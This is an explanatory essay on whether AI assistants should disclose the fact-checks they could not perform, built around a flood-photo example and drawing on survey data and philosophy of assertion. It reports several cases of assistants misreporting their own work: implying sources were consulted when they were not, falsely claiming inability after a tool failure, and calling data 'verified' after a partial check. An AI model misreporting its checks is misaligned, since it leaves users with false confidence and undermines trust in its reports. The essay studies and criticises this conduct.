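# Should AI assistants say which checks they could not perform?

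## The checks an assistant can and cannot make

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. About half of American adults now use such chatbots, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center report. People use them, among other things, to check whether something is true, such as a politician's statistic, a rumor or a photograph forwarded by a friend.

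A check is an action that yields evidence on whether a claim is true, such as searching the web, doing a calculation, or reading the date stored in a photo file. Often an assistant has no tool for the check that would settle the matter, or the tool fails, and the assistant answers anyway. An unperformed check is one that bears on the claim but that the assistant did not complete, for whatever reason.

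Estimates of how many people use chatbots to check political claims depend on the survey question. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 24 percent gave fact-checking something they had seen online or heard from someone as a reason for using chatbots on political matters. In October, Pew asked only about the 2026 elections, and 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information on them. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, cites a Pew breakdown in which 71 percent of that group wanted to check the accuracy of something they had come across elsewhere. That is a little under 6 percent of adults.

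On the social network X, people ask Grok, the network's own assistant, to check a post they doubt by replying under it, so their requests are public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. According to an earlier version of their paper, such requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the network.

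People still ask Grok to check what they see on X. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok in a 10 percent sample from January and February 2026, which implies nearly half a million in two months, or some 8,000 a day. About a quarter were rhetorical or contained no real question. Only 5 percent of the requests that Grok answered concerned the authenticity of a picture or video, but that share is probably too low. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct" but left out "is this real", the natural question to ask about a picture. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, takes its title from the Spanish version of that question, which thousands of X users ask every day.

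### Model, tools and harness

An assistant is built around a model, a large neural network trained on an enormous amount of text and pictures to continue whatever text it receives. The model takes in words and images and produces only words. By itself, it cannot open a web page or a file, and its training data stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff.

An assistant does everything beyond this through tools, which are programs outside the model that the model can call. Examples are web search and a code runner, which executes short programs the model writes. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, runs the tool calls and returns the results.

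Suppose someone asks whether a certain bridge is closed today. The harness sends the model the question, along with its standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of the search tool and the words to search for. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then either makes another call or answers. It never contacts the web itself. It has only what the harness returned, and it continues from that even if it was an error message or an empty page.

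Because the tools belong to the harness, the same model can have web search in one product and lack it in another. A company that rents a model to run its customer-service chat chooses which tools to attach, and may leave out search. Checks on pictures vary in the same way. OpenAI has a tool that looks for signs that a picture came from its own image generators. The public can use it on a separate upload page, and developers can build the same check into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface. An assistant that runs on an OpenAI model can therefore make this check only if somebody has connected it, and users can't tell from the model's name whether anybody has.

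An assistant that has a search tool may not use it. Live search takes computing power and slows the answer down, so most platforms do not run it for every question. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes how automated routing uses signals in the prompt and its context to determine when to bring in extra tools. The companies do not disclose how their routing works, and it probably changes all the time.

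The article grew out of an error ChatGPT made in January 2026. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about the event, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for that version was September 2024. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the answers differed because ChatGPT had searched only the second time. OpenAI may have adjusted the routing in between, but that matters little to a user, because the same product still skipped the check once and made it another time in response to the same question.

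Perplexity's reply to Wired was worse in one respect, because it called the premise of the question "not supported by credible reporting or official records", which most readers would take to mean that the system had just consulted some. A company spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center explains that such a flag reduces computing effort and may lead to an answer from stale data. The reader's only clue was the phrase "as of late 2025" in the middle of the reply. Wired regarded this as expected behavior that users should keep in mind, while the Tow Center regards it as a product defect because the companies advertise live search. The Tow Center's view seems stronger, since users can hardly allow for a routing decision they cannot see.

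The text of an answer seldom makes up for this. Among the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected, 30 percent named a source or gave a link, 60 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 10 percent gave a verdict with no evidence. Grok declined to judge only about 2 percent of the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer.

### A flooded street

The following example involves most of the difficulties. A picture going round a neighborhood chat group shows a street under brown water, with cars submerged to the door handles and part of a shop sign visible. A member of the group uploads a screenshot of it to an assistant and asks whether the picture is real and where it was taken.

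A user who asks whether the picture is real may want to know whether an AI system made it, whether somebody edited a true photograph, or whether it shows this week's flood. A genuine photograph of a flood six years ago passes the first two tests but still misleads the group. No single check answers all three questions, and a professional who verifies pictures would try several.

| Check | What a human verifier does | A typical assistant in late 2026 |
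|---|---|---|
| Earlier copies | Runs the picture through a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online, to see whether it is older than the flood. | Depends on the product; searching by words is common, searching by picture less so |
| Metadata | Opens the original file and reads the date, camera model and sometimes coordinates that the device stored there. | Possible with the original file and a tool that opens it; not from a screenshot |
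| Signed credentials | Looks for Content Credentials, a signed record of where the file came from and how people edited it. | Yes in Gemini; otherwise often on a separate page; a screenshot will usually have lost them |
| Watermark | Runs a detector for the invisible marks that some AI image generators put into their pictures. | Yes in Gemini, for Google's own pictures; otherwise often on a separate page |
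| Landmarks | Compares the shop sign, buildings and road markings with maps and street-level photographs, which is called geolocation. | In part; the model can suggest a place from the picture, and a word search may support it |
| The photographer | Traces whoever first posted the picture and asks when and where they took it, and whether they have other shots. | No |

Much of the difficulty comes from the screenshot, which is a new file made on the user's own phone and doesn't include whatever the original recorded about its date and camera. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini app, recommends metadata analysis only to people who have the original. No human expert could read the flood picture's metadata from the screenshot either, but an expert would know to ask for the original file. The user might well be able to get it by writing to the person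 who posted the picture in the group.

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it has a better chance of surviving. For screenshots, Google advises cropping tightly around the image. But Gemini's detector recognizes SynthID, Google's watermark, only in content from Google's own AI tools, although other companies have begun to use SynthID too. The app also limits users to roughly ten image checks in any 24 hours and notifies them when they reach the limit. Someone working through a batch of flood pictures could therefore run out of checks partway through.

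Google also has a broader detector on a standalone platform, which it opened to the public on October 7, 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the platform as covering tools from Google and its industry partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that it reads watermarks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao services as well as Google's. So if an OpenAI system had made the flood picture, a user who went to Google's detector site might find that out, while a user who asked Gemini would get a negative result from a test that could not have come out positive. OpenAI's own check has the same limit with Google's images, and OpenAI warns developers that "not detected" does not rule out another company's model.

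Google's help page lists the checks that its verification feature leaves to the user, including reverse image search and metadata analysis. But someone who has just uploaded a picture of a flooded street is unlikely to have that page open.

### Verdicts without the checks

A Maldita.es study suggests that at least one widely used assistant judges pictures poorly from appearance alone, which makes the missing checks matter more. Maldita.es and the University of Jaén compared 317 of Grok's answers about viral posts from the 2026 football World Cup with the fact-checks that Maldita.es had published. Grok was right in 69 of 72 answers about written claims, but in only 121 of 245 (49 percent) about images and videos. The most frequent error was failing to detect that material had been manipulated or generated with AI. For instance, Grok answered that an AI-made video of a dog in a Brazil shirt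 looked real. Grok also changed its verdict on the same item without any new information.

These figures come from only 46 viral items, a few of which drew many of the answers. The study did not record which tools Grok used for each answer, so it cannot show that a missing check caused any particular mistake. Still, a gap of that size between text and pictures is what one would expect if word searches settle many written claims but help much less with images.

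An experiment with text suggests more directly that access to evidence is what limits assistants. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-step scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet that had already rated them. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 using only built-in knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's struggled to retrieve anything useful. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

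That last number should not carry too much weight, because a summary of PolitiFact's own article nearly gives away the answer. Newer models will also do better on the unaided test. The experiment does show that the models could use good evidence once they had it, and that turning on a search tool did not guarantee they would find it. There may be no article to find about a photograph that appeared this morning.

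Suppose the assistant with the flood picture can only search by words. It reads the lettering on the shop sign, finds a town with a shop of that name and heavy rain this week, and replies that the picture appears genuine and probably comes from there. This may well be correct. The assistant could also add that it had no way to look for earlier copies of the picture, and that the original file might show when the camera took it. This addition is a process disclosure, which is a true statement, made unasked, about which checks the assistant did or did not make. The word "probably" gives the user a degree of confidence, but not which checks are missing or what to do next.

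It is not entirely clear whether the assistant should add the sentence. The assistant also did not telephone the photographer or consult the town's rain gauges, and a reply that listed every check it had left out would be useless. The sentence also has to be true, which requires the model to correctly identify the tools it had and what they returned.

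## Kinds of unperformed check, and how they differ from doubt and refusal

Judging whether a statement about missing checks is true requires knowing what counts as a missing check. A check bears on a claim if at least one possible result would make the claim more or less likely. The assistant has completed the check once it gets such a result, whether that result supports the claim or counts against it.

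The definition is deliberately wide. It includes checks that an assistant may skip without fault, such as calling the photographer or consulting the rain gauges, because it only determines whether a sentence like "I did not look for earlier copies" is true.

### Six reasons why a check is missing

A check can be missing for at least six reasons, and an assistant could write a different truthful sentence about the flooded-street screenshot for each one.

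| Reason | A truthful sentence |
|---|---|
| The assistant has no such tool | "I can't search by picture here, so I don't know whether this one was online before the flood." |
| The tool failed | "My web search returned an error, so I haven't found out whether this street flooded this week." |
| The tool returned nothing usable | "The town's flood page came back blank, so I learned nothing from it." |
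| The assistant could have used the tool and did not | "I judged this by eye. I can search for news of the flood, but I haven't." |
| A rule forbade it | "I'm not allowed to open the site where this picture first appeared, so I haven't seen the original post." |
| No available check could settle the matter | "The original file is gone and nothing in the picture dates it, so I know of no check that would show when someone took it." |

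Anthropic's *Vision*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, states that Claude receives no metadata with a picture. So even if a user uploads the original flood photograph, Claude can't read the date from its metadata unless the harness also provides the file and a tool that can open it.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents know when to hold back, puts missing tools and failed tools in separate categories. A missing tool is apparent from the model's tool list before work starts, but a failure becomes apparent only when the model calls the tool. The error can also show why the call failed. Anthropic's page *Web search tool* lists separate error codes for a query that is too long, too many requests and an internal fault. An assistant can shorten a query at once but can do little about an internal fault.

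A tool can fail without reporting an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signalled failures, which the tool reports as errors, from unsignalled ones, which are marked as successes but return blank, scrambled or cut-off content. Models miss unsignalled failures more easily. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of the detections behind the 58.8 percent figure may have been luck. A blank page is presumably easier to notice than a plausible wrong number, but the assistant still has to notice it without an error message.

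An assistant with a working tool may simply not call it. According to Anthropic's search page, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing facts, and answers directly on established facts, mathematics and material already in the conversation. An uploaded picture is arguably already in the conversation, although the flood it shows is a recent event. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, cite earlier work by Strauss and colleagues in which assistants gave many answers without fetching any page. Vykopal and colleagues forced search on for the four assistants they compared, so their results don't show how often the assistants would have chosen to search.

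Rules come mostly from developers, who can block websites from Claude's searches, restrict it to a list of approved ones or cap the number of searches. The reasons in the table can overlap. For example, a cap is a rule, but the assistant sees it as an error message, and a truthful statement that it could not do the check is more useful if the assistant mentions the cap.

When no available check could settle the matter, the limit lies in the evidence and would stop a human expert too. Some automated fact-checkers allow for this. Vykopal and colleagues describe one, VERIFY, that sorts claims into supported, unsupported and undecidable. An assistant is safer saying "I know of no check" than "no check exists", which is hard to get right because it covers every check that anybody might make.

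### "Could not" and "did not"

"I did not search" is true whenever the assistant has not searched, whatever the reason. "I could not search" also implies that something prevented the search. The reason matters because it determines what the user should do next. If the assistant had a search tool and did not use it, the user can ask it to search. If it has no image search, asking again is pointless, and the user should take the screenshot to a reverse image search site. If an outage prevented the search, it makes sense to wait until the tool is working again. If the original file no longer exists, the user can stop looking and treat the date as unknown.

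A false "could not" therefore does harm even when the answer contains no false fact about the world. Sethi and colleagues call one version of this "unfaithful refusal", one of their four labels for answers after a tool failure. In their example, a customer asks for an account balance, the bank's tool returns a scrambled value, and the assistant replies that it is not able to access account balances, even though the tool exists for that purpose. The customer hasn't been given a wrong balance, but may well give up on a service that would work an hour later.

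A company's own wording can make a refusal look like an inability. Anthropic's image page lists among Claude's limitations that it "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so", and cites the usage policy. This limit concerns permission, and perhaps not ability. If someone asked who was wading through the flooded street in a photo, "I can't recognize him" would suggest that a better model might, whereas "I'm not allowed to name people from their faces" would suggest asking other people, such as the neighbors.

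"Did not" can mislead as well. An assistant that has no image search and writes "I did not look for earlier copies" is telling the truth, but most readers will assume it could have looked and will ask it to. It seems best for an assistant to give the reason when it knows it, and to say only "did not" when it doesn't.

### Confidence, refusals, cutoff notices and disclaimers

Several familiar phrases resemble a disclosure of a missing check, but a disclosure would have become false if the assistant had made the check. For example, "I have not looked for earlier copies" would be false after a search for them, while "The picture is probably real" might be true whether or not the assistant had searched.

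An assistant can be confident without checking, or remain unsure after several checks. If a picture shows the Eiffel Tower above the brown water, the assistant can name Paris without a search and be both sure and right. With a different picture, it might look for earlier copies and a watermark, find neither, and then read a shop sign that belongs to a chain with forty branches. It still could not name the town after these three checks.

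The economist Keynes argued in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always adds to the "weight" of the argument, meaning how substantial a basis the conclusion rests on. An assistant that is 80 percent sure of the flood picture's location from its appearance may drop to 40 percent when it finds that the shop in question closed last year, even though it is now better informed. Keynes also held that the weights of two arguments can be compared only in a limited set of cases, which is a reason to name the checks rather than add a second percentage for "how thoroughly checked".

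American intelligence agencies make a similar separation in their rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment, and forbid them to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. "Confidence" here refers to the evidence and reasoning, so it is closer to process than it usually is in discussions of AI. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge. Earlier estimates partly explain the strictness of these rules. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, the flawed analysis that preceded the war, among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it.

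An assistant that refuses withholds the answer, whereas one that discloses an unperformed check can still answer in full. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where the model declines because answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, where it declines because it cannot answer reliably. Abstention is closer to disclosure, but an assistant can abstain without mentioning any check. For example, the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as abstentions. *RefusalBench* (2025) does require a reason, but its six grounds for declining are all defects in the information the model receives, such as ambiguity, contradiction or a false premise, rather than checks the model did not perform.

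Two other tests distinguish these behaviors. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) record whether an answer disclosed the limitation separately from whether it was useful and whether it refused too much. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model correctly told the user that the word-counting tool it was supposed to use was missing, then went ahead with the rest of the task. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model should have stopped, even though its disclosure was accurate.

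A reader asking about a flood this week needs to know whether the assistant has just searched the web. A knowledge-cutoff notice is true either way, so it leaves that unclear. Perplexity's "as of late 2025", in its reply about Maduro, had this weakness.

A standing disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears below answers whether they rest on five checks or none. Anthropic's advice to "always carefully review" Claude's readings of images is the same kind of disclaimer. Anthropic's statement that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated is far more informative. But it appears on a page for developers, where few users will see it, and it describes the model without additional tools.

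### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant does have a reverse image search, runs it on the flood picture and finds nothing. That check is complete, because a match could have come back and its absence is evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the search engine's index covers. According to TinEye, a reverse image search engine, no result means only that the picture is not in its index, which leaves out social media sites such as Facebook. Say the picture is as likely to be old as new, new pictures never produce a match, and the index holds 60 percent of the old flood pictures that people pass off as new. Finding no match then raises the chance that this one is new from 50 to about 71 percent. If the index holds only 10 percent of them, the chance rises to just 53 percent.

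The philosopher Goldberg makes the same point about news in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*. A fan who has heard nothing about a star player's trade can reasonably conclude that it hasn't happened. Goldberg's friend denied that extreme poverty had fallen, having heard nothing about it, but that was a mistake because the fall had received little coverage. At the extreme, Gemini's detector does not check a picture at all for watermarks it cannot read.

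An empty result can therefore be a completed check for one question and a failed one for another. Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list when nothing matches, and Anthropic explicitly documents that this is not an error. Sethi and colleagues rightly count "no rows returned" among their unsignalled failures, since their user wanted an account balance and an empty table doesn't contain one. An empty result also doesn't cover places the assistant didn't search. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, an event was stored in one of three systems. Two models guessed a system, got "not found" and stopped, while a third model tried all three.

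Some assistants hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a second model that reports back. If the sub-agent searched for earlier copies, the check took place, even if the assistant hasn't seen the log. But the assistant has only the report, so it would overstate its evidence by writing "I searched and found no copies." It could truthfully write "The search agent reported no copies, and I haven't seen its results." A milder form of the problem arises with a single model, because newer versions of Claude can write code that filters search results before they reach the model. Zhu and colleagues' test excludes systems with several agents, so it doesn't measure how well assistants handle sub-agents' reports.

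A check that the assistant does not know about, such as a detector site that opened after its training data ended, still counts as unperformed. The assistant can't mention that check, and its silence isn't a lie, but it would be false to say "I have done every possible check." It may also overlook checks that need no tool. Liu and colleagues gave models a location log that put a person on foot in two places about 7 kilometers apart within ten minutes, and no model worked out that this was impossible.

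The definition is wide enough to include mental arithmetic. If the caption under the flood picture gives 240 millimeters of rain, "four times the monthly average of 60", the model can confirm the ratio without a calculator, which is one completed check. Repeating the division on a calculator would be a second check, left unperformed, and no reader needs to be told about it. If the division involved two seven-digit numbers, the reader might need to know, because a model is more likely to make a mistake. The assistant may not claim to have used a calculator in either case.

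When a check is only partly completed, it is best to report which part was done and which was not. With the location log, several models called a verification tool that compared only the times of the entries, and then reported the data as verified. The times were in order, but the tool had not tested the places. An assistant that has found the flood picture's shop on a map can report the match and add that it hasn't compared the buildings. The same care is needed when one check is substituted for another. A word search for the shop's name may be very useful, but it doesn't replace a search for earlier copies of the picture.

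## The argument for disclosure, premise by premise

Suppose the assistant with the flood picture has only looked at it, and answers "Yes, this is real." The answer may well be true. The case for adding a sentence about the checks it left out rests on five premises:

1. A plain answer to "is this real?" conveys that the assistant made the customary checks.
2. If it did not make them, the answer leaves the reader with a false belief.
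3. That belief is material, meaning that it is likely to change what a reasonable reader believes or does.
4. The assistant can correct the belief cheaply.
5. A speaker should correct material false beliefs that its own answer creates, when this is cheap.

If all five premises are true, the assistant should disclose the checks it could not perform. "Customary" checks are those a careful person would normally make before answering. For a picture going round a chat group, it is customary to search for earlier copies but probably not to call the photographer.

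### What a plain answer conveys

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how speakers convey more than their words mean in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one example, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be useless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature, and listeners can infer it because they assume that the speaker is cooperating.

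On this account, cooperative speakers follow the maxim of quality by not stating what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. They follow the maxim of quantity by giving as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.

A reader can infer from these maxims that the assistant did more than look at the picture. The assistant called the picture real, and nothing suggests that it isn't trying to help, so it presumably has adequate evidence. Looking alone wouldn't provide that evidence, because a six-year-old flood looks much like a new one. If the assistant had only looked, that would also have been worth mentioning, but it didn't say so. Few readers consciously reason like this, but Grice required only that a hearer could work the implicature out.

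The reader draws only a vague conclusion, that the assistant did whatever the question called for, and may never have heard of a reverse image search. Grice expected implicatures to be indeterminate in this way, since several suppositions can make sense of the same remark. What a plain answer conveys also depends on the question. Nobody needs a search to recognize the Eiffel Tower in a photo, so the answer "Paris" conveys nothing about further checks.

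A separate debate about what entitles a person to state something flatly gives the premise more support. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert something only if they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for this view, much of which comes from ordinary conversation. People can answer almost any flat statement with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't dismiss the question by replying "I never claimed to know." Many people also think it is wrong to tell someone before a lottery draw that their ticket will lose, even though it almost certainly will. If they are right, an assistant shouldn't call the flood picture real merely because 97 percent of the pictures people upload are real.

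Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge requirement and asks only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement. This weaker rule permits the remark about the lottery ticket, but an assistant that judges pictures by eye may still not satisfy it. In the Maldita.es study, Grok was right about images and videos only about half the time, and nobody could reasonably rely on a bare verdict from an assistant with that record.

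Lackey has also described a case close to the flood picture, which Bird and Hills (2024) quote in full in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. A patient's scans arrive on his oncologist's day off. A competent student reviews them and has time to tell the oncologist only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The oncologist then tells the patient flatly that he has pancreatic cancer, which is true. Lackey thinks the oncologist knows the diagnosis but still should not have stated it flatly, because a patient expects his own specialist to have seen the results and to be able to explain them. If he asked what the scans showed and she had to admit she hadn't seen them, he would be entitled to feel "epistemically cheated".

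Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, agrees that the oncologist should not have made the statement, but for the simpler reason that she doesn't know it is true. She couldn't tell the patient how large the tumor is or whether he needs surgery. Bird and Hills see nothing wrong with her statement. They argue that a blood specialist may tell a patient he is anaemic based on a laboratory report, without seeing the underlying data, and that medicine and science could not function otherwise. They accept that a congressional committee might feel cheated by a NASA manager who testified about the cause of the Challenger disaster on the word of one colleague. They think this is because the committee had invited him to apply his expertise to exactly that question.

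The dispute has limited bearing on assistants. A user who asks "is this real?" has put the question to the assistant directly, as the committee did to its witness. Also, in the examples that Bird and Hills defend, somebody competent examined the evidence. Their blood specialist, for instance, relies on a laboratory that ran the test. An assistant that has only glanced at the flood picture has no such examination to rely on, so even a permissive view of second-hand statements doesn't justify its answer.

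*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to any calendar. The paper argues that simply by asserting this, the model presents itself as being in a position to know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes strong disagreement about which norm governs assertion, and Herman Cappelen doubts that assertion is a distinct kind of act at all. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on settling this dispute. It does depend on readers taking an answer without caveats as a sign of adequate backing, and experiments can test whether they do.

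### Whether readers expect checks from a chatbot

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) argues that language models cannot cooperate in Grice's sense. On this view, cooperation involves respect, which is a disposition to weigh the other person's goal when deciding what to say and to act accordingly. People in a joint undertaking owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them. Nobody owes it to a language model, so models must lack it, and they can neither cooperate nor assert anything. If this is right, an assistant's answer carries no implicature in the strict sense.

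Almotahari quotes an opposing argument by Freiman and Miller that airport passengers learn the same thing from a loudspeaker announcement, in the same way, whether an employee or a computer produces it. Almotahari suggests that a language model may instead resemble a reliable clock, which people read without anyone telling them anything.

But a stopped clock can mislead people too. Travelers who glance at a station clock assume that somebody keeps it running, and if it stopped an hour ago they may miss their trains. The argument for disclosure needs only a reader who forms a false belief because of the answer. Almotahari's view does affect who has to correct that belief. The station, not the clock, is responsible for hanging up an "out of order" sign. Likewise, the company that builds the assistant would have the duty to disclose, and would have to make the assistant say which checks it could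 not perform.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the intermediate position that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning even if the chatbot has no intentions. This explains what "the picture is real" means, but the sentence also implies something about checks only if readers treat the assistant as if it were cooperating.

A more practical objection is that readers may not expect a chatbot to check anything. A friend who glances at your phone and says "yeah, that's real" hasn't claimed to have searched for earlier copies, and everyone understands this. Goldberg, the philosopher who wrote on assumptions about news coverage, has a theory of assertion that strengthens this objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that how much backing a statement needs depends partly on what the speaker and hearer can reasonably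 assume they both believe, including how good the available information is likely to be. If it is common knowledge that chatbots guess, then a chatbot's answer conveys only a guess.

But users can't know this. The same assistant may search one time and not another, as ChatGPT's answers about Maduro's capture showed. People who write "@grok is this true?" under a post they doubt are presumably asking for a check. Answers also get passed on, and a member of the chat group who reads a pasted "Yes, this is real" may not know which product produced it or what tools it had. The objection would hold, though, if everybody understood that an assistant's verdicts on pictures rest on appearance alone. Readers would then no longer infer anything about checks from a plain answer, and the disclosure would be unnecessary. It would take studies of readers to find out what they infer now.

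Some assistants display the searches they ran in a panel next to the answer. Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause or through the context. In "It looks real, but I haven't looked for earlier copies," the second clause cancels the implicature that the assistant looked. A panel that shows no image search might cancel it through context. The panel has an advantage over the clause because the harness can fill it from its own record of the tool calls, whereas the clause depends on the model describing them correctly.

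That may well be enough for a professional verifier who opens the panel. Other readers would notice a missing check only if they knew what should be on the list. Six text searches look thorough to anyone who doesn't know that none of them could have found an older copy of the picture. The panel is also lost when somebody copies the answer into the chat group.

### Silence and false statements

If the assistant doesn't say that it couldn't search for earlier copies of the picture, it can leave the reader falsely believing that someone did, even if the picture is genuine. A reader who didn't think about the assistant's methods won't have this false belief, but may still be more confident in the picture than they should be.

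Calling the assistant's silence a lie would be too strong. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, defines a lie roughly as a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true but intended to create a false belief. One of her examples is "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel", said by someone who wants to pass for an expert on statistics.

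An assistant probably does not intend to deceive. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, philosophers who reserve "deceive" for intentional acts use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. According to the entry, people can also deceive by remaining silent. In one of its cases, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe without knowing its condition, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception even though Michael did not believe that the bridge was unsafe. An assistant that vouches for a picture without real evidence is in much the same position as Michael, apart from the question of intent.

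Is misleading someone by silence as bad as telling them something false? In a case philosophers often discuss, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows he has since been killed, and wants to spare her the news. Many people think it better for the doctor to answer "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" than "He's fine", although both answers leave her with the same false belief. The first answer is true and reports a check, but it omits that the result is out of date.

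Saul, in *Just go ahead and lie*, thinks that preferring misleading to lying is a mistake, except in some very special contexts, and that a person who feels a need to deceive might as well lie. Rees (2014), in *Better lie*, argues that misleading is generally worse, because a liar exploits the hearer's trust in what the speaker asserts, while a misleader also exploits the hearer's willingness to work out what the speaker means. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's view with that of Seana Shiffrin, who holds that lying is wrong in a distinctive way.

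Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the common preference for misleading over lying, arguing that lies do more damage to credibility. People who discover that a speaker has misled them can no longer trust what the speaker implies, but they can still ask a direct question and trust the answer. After a lie, they can't trust the speaker's assertions either. Webber cites a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British home secretary Michael Howard the same question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered yes or no, and so revealed that he had been trying to mislead. Webber thinks the interview may still have made Howard's assertions more credible, because Howard would not lie even then.

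By this reasoning, the false statement "I searched for earlier copies and found none" is worse than silence about the search. If the assistant says nothing, the user can still ask whether it searched and get a true answer. If the assistant has already made a false claim about what it did, its answer may be false too, so the user can no longer rely on asking.

But the option of asking only helps users who think of it. Somebody who has never heard of a reverse image search won't ask about one. They could ask the catch-all question that Webber takes from Jonathan Adler, "to the best of your knowledge, are there other relevant facts?", but few people talk to a chatbot like that. The assistant's makers also can't reply that the user should have been more suspicious. Webber, following Adler and Saul, argues that hearers don't draw implicatures at their own risk, because conversation obliges them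 to assume cooperation.

Webber therefore seems right about which is worse, but the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on that. A reader who acts on the answer without asking questions suffers the same loss in both cases. The argument only requires silence to be bad enough to justify adding one sentence.

The duty in the last premise is also fairly modest, since it covers only beliefs that the assistant's own answer creates. An assistant that translates the shop sign in the flood picture has no reason to mention earlier copies, because a translation implies nothing about whether the picture is real. In Grice's analogy, a stranded motorist may have some hope that a passing stranger will help, but he expects more, and more specific, help once the stranger joins him under the hood. Grice was attracted for a time by the idea that all conversation rests on a quasi-contract of this kind, but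 gave it up because it didn't fit quarrels or letters. It does fit a request to check a picture. Under a comparable rule in American law, people who were free to stay silent but chose to speak must not conceal facts that materially qualify their statements, according to a California case quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 1901. Concealment*.

### When a gap changes the decision

Suppose an editor wants the flood picture for a local news site. For illustration, say that publishing a true picture gains 10 points, publishing a false one loses 100, and leaving the picture out changes nothing. Making a check that would settle whether the picture is true loses 5 points, and an editor who makes it publishes only if the picture turns out to be true.

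An editor who assumes that the assistant made the customary checks puts the chance that the picture is true at 0.97. Publishing at once then appears to be worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, and checking first 0.97 × 10 − 5 = 4.7, so the editor publishes. But the assistant only looked at the picture, and on that evidence the chance is 0.80. Publishing at once is then worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −12, and checking first 0.80 × 10 − 5 = 3. An editor who is told about the missing checks will therefore check first, which raises the expected value by 15.

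The customary checks could plausibly raise the probability that such a picture is true from 0.80 to 0.97. If 80 of 100 pictures are true, and the checks catch seven in eight of the false ones and never reject a true one, then 80 true pictures and an average of 2.5 false ones pass, so about 97 percent of those that pass are true.

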